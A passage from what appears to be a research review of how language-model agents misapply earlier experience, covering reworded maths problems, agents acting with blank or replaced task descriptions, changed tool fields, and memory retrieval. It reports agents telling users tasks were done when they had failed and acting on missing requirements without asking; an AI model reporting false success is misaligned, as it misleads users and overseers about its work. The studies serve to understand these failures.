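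That may be part of it, but o1-mini also changes its answers when the prompt stays the same. On another of the hard problems, it was right in 15 of 20 identical runs. Some of the 24 reversals would have happened anyway, and comparing two runs doesn't show how many. Huang and colleagues also tried showing the models an unrelated problem from the same branch of mathematics, and the models did better with the original in 29 of 30 comparisons. So the old solution may have misled these models on particular problems, but overall it was a more useful example than an unrelated one, even where its method no longer worked. In Luchins's water jar experiments, by contrast, practice made people do worse.

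### Rewrites that keep the solution

A low score on changed problems is weak evidence that models wrongly reuse an old method if they also fail changed problems where that method still works. Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025), in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, checked this with all 1,051 problems they collected from the Putnam competition for American and Canadian undergraduates. They made four "surface" versions of each problem by renaming its variables, with names ranging from helpful to misleading to gibberish. They also made one "kernel" version, which moves the problem to a new setting where the same plan of proof works but the answer is different. For example, a question about the best proportions for a buoy with two conical ends becomes one about a buoy with a single cone. The solver still writes down the surface and volume, eliminates a variable, differentiates,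 checks the endpoints and reports the ratio.

Renaming had little effect on scores, but the new settings lowered the median model's score by 10.3 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 78.4% to 63.5%, but scored between 72.8% and 75.2% on the renamed versions. A newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, fell from 56.6% to 32.9% on a sample of 76 problems.

Hao and colleagues criticise MATH-Perturb for not separating difficulty from the type of change, but their own rewrites partly share this problem. A language model that compared the originals with the kernel versions rated only 537 of the 1,051 pairs as equally difficult. The average drop was 3.4 points on those pairs and about 10 over all the problems, so much of the kernel effect seems to come from extra difficulty. The 3.4-point drop is still larger than the drop from renaming on the same problems, which was at most 2 points. It resembles the failure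 to reuse a method that still fits, which is the opposite of the bug-fixing agent's error.

*ReTRE* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used more varied rewrites, moving 306 mathematics problems to a related science, to a distant field such as economics or law, into a table, or partly into a diagram. Gemini 3 Pro scored 93.1% on the originals, 87.5% in a related science and 84.9% in a distant field. Its score was about the same with tables (93.5%) but fell with diagrams (84.6%). Human reviewers found wrong reference answers in 4% of a sample of the related-science versions, so some of the 5.6-point drop on those versions may come from correct answers being marked wrong.

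In a more relevant experiment, they trained two copies of Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model from Alibaba, on the original problems. One copy learned from worked solutions (supervised fine-tuning), and the other from rewards for correct answers (reinforcement learning).

| Training | Originals | Related science | Distant field | Table | Diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.5% | 64.4% | 59.5% | 75.2% | 68.6% |
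| Supervised | 100% | 47.1% | 48.0% | 55.6% | 43.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 85.3% | 74.2% | 69.0% | 85.3% | 76.8% |

On every kind of rewrite, the model did worse after supervised training than with no training, even though the original solution would have worked on all of them. This is negative transfer in the strict sense, because the table includes the untrained model as a baseline. The case is extreme because the model was trained on the test problems until it got all of them right, so it had probably memorised them. Training on more varied data might do much less damage.

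Current models have far less trouble with small changes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 136 families of four questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a photograph. The questions in a family differ in names, order or layout but need the same reasoning. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The researchers also asked how often a model would answer every question in a family correctly four times in a row, which takes 16 correct answers. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this measure, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest with 92.4%.

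This is mostly a test of invariance, but some of the questions alter a well-known puzzle. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model missed the changed detail because it solved the familiar version or accepted a false premise. For example, it gave the textbook answer to a riddle whose key condition had been altered. A language model assigned these labels, and people only spot-checked them. By those labels, about 440 of nearly 59,000 answers, or 0.8%, had this fault. Most of the questions didn't resemble a familiar puzzle, so this figure doesn't measure how often models overlook a changed requirement. But it does show that models of late 2026 still make this error, even on easy questions.

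Kelly and colleagues also found that failing one question in a family only weakly predicted failing the others. When one of the better models made errors in a family, it usually answered three of the four questions correctly on all six tries and erred only on the remaining one. Anyone testing an agent with a single minimal pair could easily mistake such an isolated failure for blind reuse. Avoiding this mistake requires many pairs, repeated runs, and some rewordings that don't change the requirement.

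### Worked examples from a neighbouring task

An earlier result appears to show agents reusing examples that don't fit the task. *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025) tested ReAct, a popular prompting method in which the model writes short thoughts between its actions and starts from two worked examples. The tests used ALFWorld, a household simulated in text. It has six types of task, such as heating an object or putting two objects somewhere, and up to 80% of the actions are common to all of them. Usually, both examples are of the same type as the task. When both came from a different type, success rates fell sharply for all five models tested. Claude Opus fell from 56.6% to 6.6%, and an early GPT-4 from 23.3% to zero.

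Bhambri and colleagues conclude that the models were imitating their examples, and other results in the paper support this. GPT-3.5-Turbo fell from 27.6% to 1.6% when its examples were of the wrong type. It also fell to 1.6% when the examples were of the right type but used synonyms for the household objects, such as "aerosolbottle" for "spraybottle", so a change in what the task required was not the only change that caused such a drop. A run without any examples would be needed to tell whether the wrong examples misled the models or the models just lacked the right ones. Claude Opus scored 60% with one example of each kind, so a wrong example did not hurt its performance when a right one was also present.

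### Acting without a readable task

The models in the ReAct study are now outdated, and ALFWorld is no longer hard. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, from July 2026, completes 94.7% of ALFWorld tasks. To test how much such success depends on the task description, they removed the description.

The experiment used 400 moments from the middle of agents' sessions: 150 in ALFWorld, 150 in ScienceWorld, which simulates school science experiments in text, and 100 in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Every copy of the task description was replaced with "xxxx", while the earlier actions, the current observation and the list of available actions stayed the same. Five models each received every input ten times, with instructions to write some analysis and then either choose an action or ask the user a question.

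GPT-5.6-Sol acted anyway in 81.3% of its responses in ALFWorld, 36.7% in ScienceWorld and 94.6% in WebShop. The smaller Qwen3-8B acted in more than 90% of its responses in all three.

Liu and colleagues then compared moments when the record suggests a next step with moments when the agent still has to choose an object, destination or procedure. In the first case, for example, an agent that has just picked up a phone and walked to a closed safe will probably open the safe. The percentages below are the share of responses that were actions.

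| Model | Environment | Record suggests the next step | Choice still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | ALFWorld | 99.7% | 28.9% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | ScienceWorld | 60.2% | 1.8% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | WebShop | 100% | 89.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | ALFWorld | 99.5% | 95.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | ScienceWorld | 95.8% | 92.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | WebShop | 96.4% | 87.8% |

Except in WebShop, GPT-5.6-Sol usually asked for the task when it faced an open choice and usually continued when the next step looked obvious. Qwen3-8B continued in both situations. The two situations come from different sessions and differ in other ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the cues. Still, gaps as large as GPT-5.6-Sol's in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld are hard to explain by anything other than the cues.

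It is less clear whether acting was a mistake. The agents in the recorded sessions had a task, so their earlier choices are evidence of what it was. In one WebShop case, the record showed that the agent had selected grey curtains. Qwen3.5-Plus noted that nobody had stated the goal, assumed that grey was a requirement ("otherwise why click it?") and bought them. That guess is sensible when the record is someone else's, but the habit is dangerous when an agent reads its own record, because it can mistake an earlier wrong click for something the user wanted.

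Many of the actions were also harmless. A language model classified them by whether they depended on the missing goal. When Qwen3-8B admitted that it lacked a task in ALFWorld and acted anyway, about half of its actions depended on the goal. In WebShop almost all did, since the remaining step was often to buy. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash took 960 actions in WebShop, and in 920 of them it acknowledged that the requirements were missing, then took an action that depended on them.

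Studies of clarifying questions have also found that models notice a gap in a request and carry on without asking about it. Liu and colleagues measured how this affects success over whole sessions, using task descriptions that were damaged but still readable. In ALFWorld, they cut "put a kettle in the shelf" to "kettle shelf". GPT-5.6-Sol never asked about such fragments and hardly needed to, since it succeeded in 90% of sessions. In ScienceWorld, they removed details such as the rule for which box a result belongs in, and the model's success rate fell from 84% to 52%. In 59 of the 62 sessions it failed because of the missing details, it never asked a question, although asking would have gotten it the full task.

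### Repeating the old action under a new task

When the task description is blank, no action is clearly wrong. In their other main experiment, Liu and colleagues replaced the description with one for a different task, for which the recorded action is a mistake, and tracked the effect during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned seven open models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, on recorded sessions with complete task descriptions. They trained each model for 800 updates in each environment.

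They first measured attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each earlier part of its input as it produces the next word. For each recorded response, they averaged the attention from its words to the words of the task description, across all layers and all the attention units, or heads, in each layer. Every version of a model processed the same 500 recorded inputs and responses per environment, so differences in what the versions would write could not affect the averages. Attention to the task fell overall as training went on, and attention to the current observation rose. In 20 of the 21 combinations of model and environment, attention to the task fell in most heads.

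This is an indirect measure. The words after the task description can carry information about it, so a model might use the task while paying little attention to the original words. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this, and it is why they also tested behaviour. They built 458 cases by keeping everything in a recorded situation except the task. If the recorded action selects blue on a product page, for example, the new task might ask for red. By replaying the simulations, they checked that the new task was still achievable and that the old action conflicted with it. Each model gave five responses per case, and the researchers calculated

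source-action persistence = responses that repeat the recorded action ÷ all responses

Unlike a drop in accuracy, this counts a specific error, doing the old thing after the request has changed.

| Model | Environment | Before training | After 20 updates | After 800 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | ALFWorld | 0.6% | 3.5% | 14.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | ScienceWorld | 0.6% | 1.6% | 6.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | WebShop | 7.4% | 5.5% | 12.0% |
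| Llama-3.1-8B | ALFWorld | 2.6% | 11.1% | 42.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ScienceWorld | 0.0% | 1.8% | 16.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | WebShop | 0.1% | 3.4% | 19.5% |
| Ministral-8B | ALFWorld | 6.0% | 14.0% | 55.0% |
| Ministral-8B | ScienceWorld | 2.2% | 8.6% | 33.1% |
| Ministral-8B | WebShop | 4.9% | 1.9% | 22.9% |

Persistence rose in 20 of the 21 combinations. An untrained model might score low because it gets the response format wrong, since the formula counts an unreadable response as no repeat. But persistence also rose in 20 of the 21 combinations when measured from update 20 to update 800, and format errors should matter less by update 20. The larger model, Qwen3-32B, ended with higher persistence than Qwen3-8B in all three environments.

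This is the best evidence in this group of studies that training on one set of tasks can make an agent more likely to repeat an old action. It would be stronger if it included how often each model takes the recorded action under its original task. Training presumably raises that rate too, so part of the rise in persistence could come from the model taking those actions more often in general, while the task influences its choice as much as before.

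Training on all three environments together gave lower persistence in ALFWorld than training on ALFWorld alone (7.2% against 14.3%), but made little difference in the other two. Another possible remedy is to have the agent restate the task before it acts. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on GPT-5.4 demonstrations that always began by restating the task, but persistence still rose during training. In one case the new task was to put two cellphones in a safe, and the agent was holding a phone next to a drawer. It restated the task correctly, then put the phone in the drawer, as the recorded agent had done. It could have taken the phone out again, but a developer who read only the first line of its reasoning would have thought that it understood the task.

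Reinforcement learning did not prevent the problem. Qwen3-4B's persistence in WebShop rose from 10.0% to 34.8% after 200 reinforcement learning updates, whereas supervised training had left it at 8.6%. In ReTRE, reinforcement learning improved results on every rewrite, but the old solution still worked in all of those rewrites, while the old action is wrong in Liu and colleagues' cases. A training method that strengthens a habit could produce both results. This is only a guess, because the two studies used different models and very different tasks, but it is a reason not to take good scores on reworded problems as evidence that an agent will notice a changed requirement.

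### A training penalty for ignoring the task

Much as in shortcut learning, supervised fine-tuning rewards a model for predicting the recorded response, whether it infers that response from the task or from the rest of the context. Liu and colleagues propose adding a term to the training loss, Task-Perturbed Negative Log-Likelihood (TPNLL), that penalizes the model for ignoring the task.

The negative log-likelihood of a response is a measure of how badly the model predicts it. For each word, or part of a word, one takes the probability that the model gave it, and then minus the logarithm of that probability. The average over the response is low when the model found the response easy to predict. For each training example, TPNLL computes this average twice for the same recorded response. L_src is the value with the original task in the prompt, and L_rep is the value after a similar but different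 task has taken its place. Their ratio is

ρ = L_rep ÷ L_src

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the model uses the task, the recorded response should be harder to predict under the wrong one, and ρ should be above 1. If it ignores the task, ρ is close to 1.

How large ρ ought to be depends on the example. Opening a fridge may suit both tasks, while clicking "blue" suits only one. TPNLL therefore takes its standard from a frozen copy of the model as it was before fine-tuning. That copy's ratio for the same example is ρ₀. The total loss is

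loss = ordinary fine-tuning loss + 0.3 × average of max(0, log ρ₀ − log ρ)

The max means that the penalty applies only when the ratio has fallen below its starting value.

This example uses invented numbers and pairs the recorded repair of the date function with the replacement task "write a test that reproduces this bug". Before training, L_src is 0.8 and L_rep is 1.2, so ρ₀ is 1.5. Ordinary fine-tuning makes the repair easy to predict under either request, lowering L_src to 0.20 and L_rep to 0.22. This reduces ρ to 1.1, so the penalty is 0.3 × (log 1.5 − log 1.1), or about 0.09. If L_rep had fallen only to 0.30, ρ would still be 1.5 and there would be no penalty. Training can therefore make the repair easier to predict without a penalty, provided that L_src and L_rep fall by the same proportion.

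The method needs no demonstration of the right behaviour for the replacement task, which saves work, but it only protects the sensitivity the model had at the start. It also averages over the whole response, including the written reasoning, so a model could keep its ratio up by staying sensitive to the task when restating it but still choosing the same action, as happened with the phone and the drawer.

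In practice it helped. Liu and colleagues tested the trained models on types of task or categories of product that they had held out of training. Qwen3-8B's results, averaged over three training runs, were:

| Training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 54.9% | 25.4% | 47.3% | 42.5% |
| Fixed gap of 0.5 between L_rep and L_src | 58.6% | 30.9% | 47.0% | 45.5% |
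| TPNLL | 59.4% | 32.3% | 51.0% | 47.6% |

The average gain was 5.5 points for Qwen3-14B and 3.3 for Llama-3.1-8B. With only three runs, some of the individual gains are uncertain. In ALFWorld, for example, Qwen3-8B's 4.5-point gain is about as large as the spread between runs of ordinary fine-tuning, while the ScienceWorld gain is much larger. TPNLL also reduced persistence and kept attention to the task higher than ordinary fine-tuning did.

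The benefit depended on the choice of replacement task. By default, TPNLL picks one of the ten training tasks whose wording is closest to the original. When the researchers picked replacements at random, most of the benefit disappeared, and ScienceWorld success was 24.7%, slightly below ordinary fine-tuning. They suggest that a random task is often so unrelated that the recorded response is already unlikely under it. The model can then keep its ratio high by detecting an unrelated request, without learning to tell similar requests apart. If that is right, a training contrast, like a good test case, needs to change little besides the requirement.

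Liu and colleagues adapted the idea to reinforcement learning. They took some of the responses that had earned below-average rewards and also discouraged them under a similar task. Qwen3-4B's success rate on held-out ALFWorld tasks rose from 46.7% to 59.4%, and its success rates in the other two environments rose by about four points. Its persistence in WebShop fell from 34.8% to 28.4%, still nearly three times its level before any training.

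These experiments all used text simulations, where an action is a short command and the task fits in a sentence or two. A real repository gives a model far more context to follow, and its task descriptions are often longer and vaguer. The researchers used TPNLL only on models with up to 14 billion parameters. They tested GPT-5.6-Sol with missing or damaged task descriptions but not with replaced tasks, so they did not measure how often a leading model repeats an old action when the new request is clear.

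## Experiments that change the tools under an experienced agent

Sometimes a user wants the same result as last time, but the tool has changed, so the call that used to produce that result no longer does. An agent that remembers its earlier work may repeat the old call. Three studies from 2026 observed agents in this situation. They differ mainly in what the agent sees when the old call goes wrong.

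### A calendar that renames a field

Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, built three small services: a calendar, a task list and a mail client. Each has two versions that differ in one detail. The agent receives each tool's name, description and arguments. It can also search the current documentation and read back what the service has stored.

In the calendar case, the agent first schedules a meeting on version A of the service, where participants go in a field named "attendees". The user then asks for a security review with Grace and Erin. By then the service runs version B, which names the field "guests", as the tool definition shows. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote "attendees" anyway. The service returned a response saying that it had accepted the request, ignored the unknown field and stored a meeting with no participants. The agent told the user that it had scheduled the event.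 Without the earlier task, the same model used "guests" and succeeded.

Other changes replaced an end time with a duration, or the priority labels "urgent" through "low" with "p0" through "p3". Some changed only what a number means, which leaves the tool definition the same in both versions. For example, priority 1 might change from meaning the highest priority to meaning the lowest, or day 0 from Monday to Sunday.

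Xu and colleagues tested agents on each final task after no earlier task, an earlier task on the same version (valid experience), or an earlier task on the other version (outdated experience). They tested every change in both directions and counted an earlier task only if the agent had completed it correctly. They ran 12,624 episodes across six models and excluded 136, mostly because the agent never completed the earlier task correctly.

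They also varied the documentation. The incomplete version gave only a number's range, such as "an integer from 1 to 4". In that condition, the user explained what the numbers meant in the earlier request but not in the final one.

| What changed | Where the current rule appears | No experience | Valid experience | Outdated experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of a number | Nowhere (incomplete documentation) | 63% | 100% | 23% |
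| Meaning of a number | Documentation | 88% | 100% | 42% |
| Field or value | Documentation | 100% | 100% | 26% |
| Field or value | Tool definition and documentation | 100% | 100% | 49% |

The first row has the most striking numbers, but the agent is least at fault there. For example, the user had said that priority 4 was the highest, and neither the definition nor the documentation contradicted this. Agents without experience were largely guessing. They succeeded in every run where January was month 1, and in 40% of runs where it was month 0. Agents with outdated experience followed a rule that was always wrong, when guessing would often have been right.

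The last row is better evidence that agents reuse a method even when they have enough information to avoid the mistake, since they could see the right field name. About half of the runs failed on tasks that agents without experience always completed, which is negative transfer in the strict sense.

### One success and the checking stops

Agents without experience searched the documentation in every run when only the documentation listed the fields, and in 70% of runs when the meaning of a number had changed. Agents with experience, whether valid or outdated, searched before their first write in at most 6% of runs. In one run, GLM-5.3-Flash noticed that the definition no longer listed the duration field but used it anyway: "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same."

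Success usually depended on whether the agent read back the stored result. In one set of 350 runs with outdated experience, 281 began by repeating the old usage. In 97 of these, the agent then read back the result, and 94 of those runs succeeded. Of the 184 runs where it didn't, 183 failed. The pooled averages are a poor guide to any particular model, because models differed widely in how often they read back results. Qwen3.8-Flash read back every write and always succeeded in these runs, whereas MiniMax-M3 never did and succeeded in 5%.

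Users would rarely have learned of a failure from the agent. It reported that the task was done in 347 of 348 failed runs with complete documentation, and in 92% of failed runs with incomplete documentation. Xu and colleagues identified these reports by keywords such as "scheduled", so a few labels may be wrong, but too few to affect the result.

Success fell as outdated experience accumulated, from 46% after one earlier task to 33% after three and 26% after ten. With valid experience, it stayed between 97% and 100%. Extra practice similarly hurt people's performance on Luchins's water jar problems.

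The effect also depended on how the agent stored its experience. In this comparison, the final task relied on information from the earlier one, such as who "my review panel" was. Compared with valid experience, outdated experience lowered the success rate by 53 percentage points when it was in the conversation, 30 when it was a saved skill with a note, 27 when it was in a memory file, and 20 when it was in notes retrieved from that file. Agents with notes searched the documentation in 24% to 34% of runs, compared with 2% for agents with the conversation, which may explain part of the difference.

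### What each remedy achieved and cost

Xu and colleagues tried several remedies on agents whose conversations contained outdated experience. For comparison, agents with valid experience needed about three model calls per task.

| Documentation | Addition | Success | Model calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | None | 46% | 4.0 |
| Complete | Version number and update notice | 50% | 3.9 |
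| Complete | Order to read the documentation, in the system prompt | 29% | 4.0 |
| Complete | The same order, in the user's message | 99% | 3.7 |
| Complete | The documentation itself, in the tool description | 55% | 3.6 |
| Complete | The documentation itself, in the system prompt | 54% | 3.5 |
| Complete | The documentation itself, in the user's message | 99% | 2.9 |
| Complete | Service returns the stored object after each write | 79% | 4.6 |
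| Complete | Order to read back the result and correct it | 91% | 6.5 |
| Incomplete | None | 23% | 4.8 |
| Incomplete | Order to read the documentation, in the user's message | 25% | 5.1 |
| Incomplete | Order to read back the result and correct it | 69% | 10.6 |

The instruction to read the documentation backfired when it was in the system prompt, because agents followed it in 98% of runs in the earlier task but only 4% in the final one. They presumably thought they already knew the answer. The instruction worked when it was in the user's message, but only if the documentation contained the answer. When nothing had changed, it also raised input tokens by 40% and calls from 2.9 to 3.6 without improving success.

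Of the remedies tested, only checking the stored result after a write helped much when the documentation was incomplete, and it took more than three times as many calls as valid experience did. Having the service return the stored object takes fewer calls, but the agent still has to notice the mistake. In 59 of the 77 remaining failures, the agent received a visibly wrong object and did not write again. Xu and colleagues did not test a service that rejects unknown fields, which would have exposed the "attendees" mistake at once.

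### Histories that researchers write

Many studies of agent memory give the agent a history that the researchers wrote. Xu and colleagues compared such histories with the agent's own earlier work on the same tasks. When the written history included a step that read back the stored result, agents with outdated experience succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 46% after their own work. The agents copied this check along with the call, and 84% read back what they had written, up from 30%.

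Tidy, written histories can therefore hide most of the problem. With them, outdated experience lowered success by 11 points instead of 54. Removing the check lowered success to 58%, still above the 46% with real histories, so the check isn't the only difference between the two.

These results all come from a minimal harness and synthetic services with one change at a time. Xu and colleagues did not test the strongest models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The six models they did test varied a lot, so a stronger one might well check its work unprompted.

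### Tools that stop working partway through a session

In Ye's set-shifting test, from July 2026, an outdated choice produces a visible failure. The main version has three groups of five tools, all of which find a free meeting slot and take the same arguments. Only one group works at a time, and calls to the others return a bare failure message. The group that works changes without notice while the agent handles a series of similar scheduling requests.

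Group A works for the first 15 turns and group B for the next 25. Ye then saves the session and resumes it three times: with A working again, with B still working, and with C working for the first time. After turn 65, Ye splits each of the two branches with a change again in the same way. Branches that share a history differ only in which group works next, so comparing them isolates the effect of the change.

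The score multiplies the agent's results after each change. If s₁ is the share of its slot-finding calls that go to the working group after the first change, s₂ the share after the second, and so on, then

set-shifting accuracy = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₖ

A low score can mean that an agent is stuck, or just that it is hedging. An agent that always calls the working group and one spare has a share of 0.5 each time, so after two changes it scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, even if it finishes every job. GPT-5.5 behaved much like this. When the working group changed from A to B and back to A, the model completed every turn after the return, but its accuracy was 0.27.

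Ye then added an adaptive prompt that told the agent to reuse whichever tool had just succeeded, switch groups as soon as that tool failed, and avoid mixing groups in one turn.

| Model | Accuracy, ordinary prompt | Accuracy, adaptive prompt | Turns that missed a newly working group, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 18% → 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.38 | 0.74 | 36% → 0% |
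| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.25 | 0.32 | 61% → 52% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 34% → 44% |

GPT-5.5's score overstates its improvement. The model already called the working group on most turns, so the prompt mainly stopped the extra calls, which the score penalises. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had more to fix. In one session it kept trying group A after both changes, noted "All failed", took a time from a time-zone tool and drafted the email anyway. It did this on all 25 turns after the second change.

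The two weaker models barely responded to the prompt, for different reasons. Gemini had usually settled on group B before C replaced it, and when it missed C it nearly always went back to B, which is consistent with a habit that persisted after it stopped being useful. MiMo had settled on B in only 2 of 16 sessions, so its trouble seems to be finding a working group at all.

In a small rerun of four or five sessions per model, clearer error messages that added a notice that the tool was temporarily unavailable hardly changed the accuracy of GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

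### A direction carried into the next level

In *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3*, Wu, Passenger and Song (2026) tracked outdated rules through the files an agent writes. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and must work out what a few numbered actions do. Clearing a level loads another, which may work differently. The agent carries only its scripts and notes from one turn to the next, though it can search the harness's log of every move.

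In one game, the action that brings two markers together on level 4 has the opposite effect on level 5, and the effect flips again on level 6. In all three runs, Claude Opus 5 used the level-4 direction on level 5. In two runs, it then rewrote its scripts to make the direction a parameter that it had to supply each time it ran them. On level 6, it tried both values and had the right one within a few actions. In the third run, it only corrected the stored value, used that value on level 6, and was wrong again.

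Wu and colleagues call this negative transfer, but they didn't test an agent that started on level 5 without having played level 4, and such an agent might have guessed wrong too. The mistake also did little harm, since the run that made it twice still cleared all 183 levels and had the best efficiency score of the study's seven runs.

Agents seldom reused a whole script on a later level. Only 33 of the 630 calls between scripts crossed from one level to another, and the agents abandoned 74% of the scripts they had written before a level change. Many scripts contained details of one level, such as a board size of 19 by 19. The agents retyped the general rules into new scripts instead of calling the old ones, and sometimes retyped an outdated constant along with the rules.

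The agents never cleaned up their notes. In one game, the notes contain a correct description of the player's piece, then a wrong "correction", then the first description again, with nothing marked as withdrawn. This agent could check the log to see which description was right. An agent that retrieved a few lines from such notes and had no log could easily pick up the wrong ones.

### How the three designs compare

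| Study | What follows an outdated action | Comparison | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | The same acceptance as for a correct one | Agents without experience | Reading back the stored result |
| Ye | A bare failure message | The same session without the change | A prompt to switch after failure, for two of four models |
| Wu and colleagues | A visible move in the wrong direction | None | Making the direction a parameter |

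Only the first design shows that agents with experience did worse than agents without it. In the other two, agents kept making their old choices even when they could see that something had gone wrong, briefly with Claude Opus 5 and for dozens of turns with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Because the models and tasks differ, we can't tell from this contrast how much clear feedback helps. *When Tools Fail* (2026) compared tool failures with and without explicit errors within one benchmark. Xu and colleagues report that recovery was 37% lower when a tool failed without an explicit error.

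The parameter and the read-back both compensate for the agent storing a rule without a reminder that it might change. The parameter makes the agent choose a value before it acts. The read-back exposes a wrong value afterwards, so it also works when the agent doesn't know which rule might have changed.

### How often real tools change silently

A real agent can fail as in the calendar case only if a tool changes, the service still accepts the old call, and that call now does something else. Most of the evidence concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools through programs called servers.

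Tools change often, but unevenly. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied 515 MCP servers and found that later releases had modified 32.5% of the original tools and dropped another 22.1%. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) tracked the public MCP registry for 89 days. About 12% of entries changed within 30 days, but three quarters of the entries with enough observations never changed.

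*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) reports that 40.6% of servers with several published versions had changed silently. Most of these servers had reworded descriptions, which don't necessarily affect calls. The registry doesn't record tool definitions, so it can't show whether an old call still works.

*SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) compared tool definitions across successive releases of 39 MCP packages. Of 1,197 changes to a tool's arguments, 580 left every old call valid and 617 made at least some old calls invalid. What happens when an agent makes an invalid call depends on whether anything checks it.

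Often an agent gets no sign that its request was wrong. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested live commercial services with slightly wrong requests. One people-search service expected a company size written as "51,200". Given "51-200", it returned 160,884 people, exactly as many as with no size filter. When a rule appeared only in prose, 44 of 61 wrong requests failed without an error. When software could check the rule, all 111 wrong requests produced an error. But 110 of those errors came from Monid, the intermediary that carried the requests and with which the researchers are affiliated, so a service that an agent calls directly may be less strict. Four of five services ignored a parameter they had never declared, as the calendar ignored "attendees", though five is a tiny sample.

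The same valid call can also have different effects in different versions of a tool. Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, found that GitHub's MCP server, given only a name, creates a public repository in version 1.3.0 and a private one in 1.4.0. An agent used to the private default would expose its user's code if the server were rolled back to 1.3.0 before its next call. An agent that works with several services can face the same problem without any version change. Xu and colleagues point out that priority 1 is the highest in some interfaces to the task manager Todoist and the lowest in others.

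These studies show that each part of the problem is common enough to worry about, but none measures how often an agent's saved call goes wrong.

### When old experience is worth using

Agents can score lower on changed tools for reasons other than outdated experience. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, GPT-5.4's score fell by 13.7% on altered servers, but the benchmark included no prior practice on the originals. The models also did worse on older releases of real servers than on current ones. A more likely explanation is that the tasks best suited the version on which the researchers had checked that they were solvable. Adding a memory module raised GPT-5.4's score on the altered servers from 6.24 to 6.71 out of 10.

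Valid experience is also worth a lot. With incomplete documentation, it raised success from 63% to 100% in Xu and colleagues' experiment and cut the model calls from 5.1 to 3.1 per task. Suppose that a fraction p of an agent's tools have changed since it last used them. If it relies on its experience, its expected success rate is

100% − 77p percentage points

because success is 100% when the experience is valid and 23% when it is outdated. This beats the 63% of an agent without experience unless p exceeds 37/77, or about 48%. If 12% of the tools had changed, the experienced agent would still succeed about 91% of the time.

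The calculation gives a different result when the tool definition lists the current fields. Agents without experience then always succeeded, so experience could only save effort. With 12% of the tools changed, it would lower success to about 94%. *The World Won't Stay Still* (Xu et al., 2026) similarly reports that records from earlier versions of an environment reduced the number of tool calls but did not raise success, and in several settings lowered it.

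Both calculations treat all failures as equally bad. A meeting created without participants is easy to fix, but the harm from briefly making a repository public may not be. A developer could let an agent rely on its experience for most calls and have it read back the result only for writes that would be hard to undo.

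## Experiments on reusing memories and skills in other tasks

In the calendar experiments, the agent had only a few earlier jobs to remember. An agent that has worked for months may have thousands. They won't all fit in the model's input, so the harness has to select a few for each new task.

Harnesses often select by text similarity. After each task, the harness stores the task description with a record of what the agent did. An embedding model, which is a neural network, turns the description into a list of numbers, and texts with similar wording and subject matter get similar lists. When a new task arrives, the harness converts its description in the same way and compares it with every stored one. The usual measure is cosine similarity,

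cos(q, r) = (q · r) ÷ (‖q‖ × ‖r‖)

where q and r are the two lists. It is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and near 0 when the texts are unrelated. The harness copies the highest-scoring records into the model's input as examples.

Suppose a maintainer asks for a test that reproduces the leap-year bug. The top-ranked record will probably be the agent's earlier repair of that bug, because the two descriptions share nearly all their words. A record of reproducing some other bug would show the right method, but it will probably rank lower because its description has different file and function names. The score measures surface similarity, and the few words about whether the tests should pass or fail at the end barely change it.

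### Agents follow the records they retrieve

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied three agents with this kind of memory. One writes code to answer clinicians' questions about health records, one plans a car's path, and one identifies attacks in network traffic. The agents ran mostly on GPT-4o-mini, now an old model. The more a retrieved task resembled the current one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output. The paper calls this experience-following.

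That correlation is weak evidence of copying, because similar tasks usually have similar right answers. In a better test, researchers kept the driving agent's retrieved records but replaced their stored outputs with correct ones. Performance improved immediately, so the agent's behaviour depended on what the records contained.

The same test showed error propagation, in which an agent copies a mistake from a record, the harness stores the new run, and the agent retrieves the mistake from that run in later tasks. When the harness stored every run, or let a language model decide which runs to store, the driving agent fell further and further behind the version with corrected records. The table gives success rates for all three agents.

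| What the harness stores | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the starting records | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every run | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Runs a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| The same, deleting records that led to poor results | 32.0% | 34.0% | 53.1% |
| Runs that match the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |
| The same, deleting records that led to poor results | 42.7% | 51.8% | 67.7% |

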